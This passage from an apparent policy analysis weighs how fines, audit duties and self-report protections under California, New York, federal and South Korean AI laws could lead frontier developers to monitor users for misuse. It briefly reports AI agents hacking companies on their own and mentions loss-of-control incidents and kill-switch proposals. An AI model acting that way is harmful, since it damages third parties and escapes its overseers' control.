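| Programme duty alone | $1.9 million a year | Fails even if the state always catches the developer | Works if the chance of being caught is above 63% |
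| Diligence trigger alone | $31.7 million per missed incident | Fails | Fails |
| Protected self-reports alone | No fine applies | Monitoring still loses $700,000 a year | The same |
| Programme duty with fully protected self-reports | $700,000 a year | Works above 70% | Works above 23% |

Protection alone fails because this developer's monitoring wouldn't pay for itself even if reporting cost nothing.

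A programme duty combined with protection can lead a developer to monitor when neither would alone. Suppose a developer has broken New York's rule before, and faces a $3 million fine with a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Under the duty, not monitoring then costs it an average of $900,000 a year. With the duty alone, monitoring costs $1.9 million, so the developer would rather risk the fine. With protection alone, monitoring costs $700,000 and not monitoring costs nothing, so it still has no financial reason to monitor. With both, monitoring costs $700,000, which is less than the average cost of not monitoring, so the developer monitors.

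Full protection also removes a developer's reason to hide an incident it finds. A programme duty alone can make the developer look for incidents, but reporting one would still cost $20 million, much more than hiding it.

In practice the protection would be partial. If it halved the cost of reporting to $10 million, the programme duty would need an expected fine of $1.3 million a year, which is more than California's maximum can produce. The developer would still prefer to hide an incident unless the fine for hiding, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeded $10 million. With a one in four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. If auditors who sampled alerts raised the chance to three in four, a fine of about $13.3 million would be enough. The New York legislature's original maximum of $30 million for repeat violations would have covered that, but the final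 maximum of $3 million doesn't.

The number of violations matters as much as the maximum penalty for each one. If a law counted each month without proper monitoring as a separate violation, a year of neglect could cost $12 million at California's rate and $34 million at New York's. A programme duty alone would then work if the chance of being caught were above 16 per cent in California or 6 per cent in New York. Legislators could make the law count violations monthly by adding one sentence to the clause.

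These results depend on invented figures, but one of them holds even when the figures change a lot. A penalty that depends on a catastrophe has to grow as catastrophes become rarer, while a penalty for not having a programme only has to cover the programme's cost. If incidents came once in a thousand years instead of once in ten, a programme duty would need an expected fine of just over $1 million a year, and a diligence trigger would need about $1.7 billion for each missed incident.

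If a company already runs a monitoring system, the law would have to fine it for leaving out a particular safeguard, such as a classifier for questions about nerve agents. A rule that its existing fraud detection could satisfy would not change what the company does.

### What lawmakers are considering

| Measure | What it does or would do | Does it require looking for misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| California's executive order, September 2026 | Orders advice on audits, verified frameworks, shutdown and a wider definition of incidents | No |
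| California's recommendations, November 2026 | Propose state safety standards, outside verification and wider incident reporting | Not expressly, though standards for released models could include it |
| New York's AI office | Receives reports, can make some rules and recommends changes to the RAISE Act | Not at present |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals in Congress | Create a federal regulator and evaluations of advanced models | Not in their main published features |
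| White House Accord | Commits companies to internal safety teams and outside auditors | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Sets safety duties for the most powerful models | Reportedly requires a system for monitoring safety incidents |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, after the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law. The first would require large frontier developers to host independent verification organisations in their labs for periodic audits. The second would have these organisations check the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and the third would have them confirm that a "kill switch" for frontier models works. The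 fourth would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

None of these would require a developer to look for misuse. Newsom's order cites apparent attempts by individuals to build biological weapons with AI as one of its reasons, but the wider definition it asks about concerns models that escape control. Verifying frameworks could still help indirectly, because someone outside the company would check whether it kept any promises it had made about monitoring. Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised SB 53 for offering no systematic way to do this, so that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

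Some of those attempts are known because a company was looking for them. Anthropic disclosed that it had found and blocked people who were using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). SB 53 generally doesn't require companies to report blocked attempts, so the state depends on them to do so voluntarily.

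The agency's advice went further than the questions in the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, describes recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how far AI is used to design its own successors.

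The word "deployment" is California's best basis for a programme duty. A standard for released models could require a developer to screen for chemical and biological weapons, and a verification organisation could test the screening. But a standard could equally well cover only tests of how the model answers dangerous questions. Those tests show whether a model could help an attacker, but they can't detect that it is already doing so.

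California has also begun to create the auditors that such a system would need. In September, Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, so a new audit duty could hardly work before mid-2027.

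The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the recommendations might lead to a special legislative session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has since promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

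California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Any duty to search for misuse would have to be in the safety standards, because the other measures deal with what the models themselves might do.

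### New York

New York has split the work of applying the RAISE Act between two new bodies. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive incident reports. It opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will pursue violations of the act in court.

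A specialist unit should raise the chance of catching a company that breaks the law, which matters a lot when the maximum fines are so low. Spangler notes that the attorney general's office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. An employee who knew about thousands of unread alerts could use it, though the backlog alone might not break any law.

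DIGIT could use its rules to put some pressure on companies to look. For instance, it could define "learning" a fact to include the moment a company's software raises a serious alert, so the company couldn't delay the 72-hour deadline by leaving the alert unopened. A rule that treated a company as learning facts it had never collected would be much easier to challenge, because the act ties the deadline to what the company learns.

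If DIGIT concludes that the act needs a monitoring duty, it can recommend one to the legislature. Spangler reports that the office will propose changes to the act and report annually on the safety of frontier models. In September it had just announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. Large developers must pay assessments that fund the state's oversight, so the office shouldn't have to rely entirely on the general budget to hire the specialists it needs.

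Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could help another state notice that a company had reported an incident in New York but not there, though it wouldn't reveal an incident that the company had never found.

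### Washington and Seoul

Members of Congress had put forward three substantial frontier AI proposals by early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could still add a monitoring duty.

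Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original bill of July 2026 combined independent audits and incident reporting with continuing risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A continuing assessment could draw on how people misuse a model, much as it does under the EU code, but a company could also base it on laboratory tests.

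Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Its name can mislead here, where the subject is monitoring users. Before he introduced it, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate risks and report them. Those monitors would watch the company, and they would learn about misuse only if their job included checking how the company watches its users.

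Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would require incident reporting and impose civil penalties. If the standards covered monitoring, the evaluators could easily inspect a company's backlog of alerts. However, most measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law.

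The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision fits an AI agent that hacks a company on its own much better than a chatbot that answers a poisoner's questions. If courts also applied the provision to misuse, developers would have a stronger reason to prevent attacks, and so to look for people planning them.

An earlier Senate draft came closer to a diligence rule. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, and that their draft would override state AI laws. A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions, and a court might decide that these include monitoring users. But the court would probably decide this only after somebody had been hurt, and the low odds of a catastrophe would weaken the incentive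 to monitor, as they do under a diligence trigger.

Advocacy groups have concentrated on who sets the rules and who checks compliance. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. These would provide most of what a programme duty needs, but the standards would still have to require monitoring.

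A federal law could also change where reports go. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's emergency office may designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, even if they don't require a report to California. A developer could then meet its state duty by following the federal rule. Unless the two governments shared their reports, California might no longer learn of incidents that are now reported to it.

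The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Donald Trump in September.

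If the standards cover detecting misuse, the Accord would combine a programme with an audit sooner than any of the bills could, but without the fine that makes the combination work in the model. A company that broke its voluntary commitment might lose the administration's goodwill, which could be worth far more than $3 million to a firm that wants government contracts, but its rivals and the public couldn't enforce the commitment.

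South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, may come closest to an existing programme duty outside the EU. It reportedly requires developers of the most powerful models to set up a risk-management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them. A company without such a system breaks the law before any incident occurs, whereas a duty to report applies only after one. How much a company must search depends on what counts as monitoring. It might comply with a hotline and a team that follows up complaints, without ever examining how people use its model.

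### The case for waiting

Supporters of the present laws can argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write a good monitoring standard. In its November report on SB 53, co-written by Ziosi, the Carnegie Endowment describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in poor methods, but delay may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose information that later laws can build on. Brookings also describes disclosure as a way to create the information that future AI policy will need.

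The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Newsom's request. It recommended that the state "trust but verify". In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also anticipates further laws, particularly if models from smaller companies become dangerous.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to be patient about monitoring rules in particular. A rule written in 2024 might have required companies to read samples of chatbot conversations, which would have worked poorly for AI agents that take thousands of actions over several days. A fixed detection target could also push every company towards the same classifier, so an attacker who learned to evade it at one company would evade it at all of them. SB 53 had applied for less than a year when the November recommendations appeared, and California's first annual summary of incidents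 isn't due until 2027.

But the present laws are poorly suited to collecting evidence about undetected misuse. Suppose six developers each have a reportable incident once a decade, a rate far higher than is likely. Under the model's figures, they would together learn of about one incident every eight years if none of them monitored its users, and about one every two years if all of them did. A legislature that waited for reports before deciding whether to require monitoring could wait a very long time, and it would receive the fewest reports where monitoring was worst.

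The Carnegie report accepts part of this point. It calls for fuller information about serious incidents and says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It also treats how much detail companies put in their frameworks and how officials sort incident information as choices that will shape the state's oversight for years.

Regulators could also gather evidence sooner through reports of near misses and voluntary reporting channels, which Wei and Heim's work on incident reporting considers alongside mandatory reports of serious harm. Regulators could learn something about both the danger and the developer's safeguards from a blocked attempt to get instructions for a nerve agent, and blocked attempts are likely to be much more common than successful attacks. However, the companies that look hardest would have the most near misses to report, so regulators would have to avoid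 treating a high number as a sign of a dangerous model.

Legislators could also ask large developers to report each quarter on their monitoring, including what share of use they screened, how many conversations they flagged, how many their staff read and how long the staff took. These reports would require no new searches and no users' names, and regulators could use them to compare companies without waiting for a disaster. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes California's existing confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries, where the state could also collect these figures.

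The figures would need checking, because a company could raise its classifier's threshold until there were few enough alerts for staff to read them all. An auditor with 100 test conversations would notice the change. After a year or two, the state would know what detection rates companies achieve and at what cost, which is most of what it would need to set a minimum rate.
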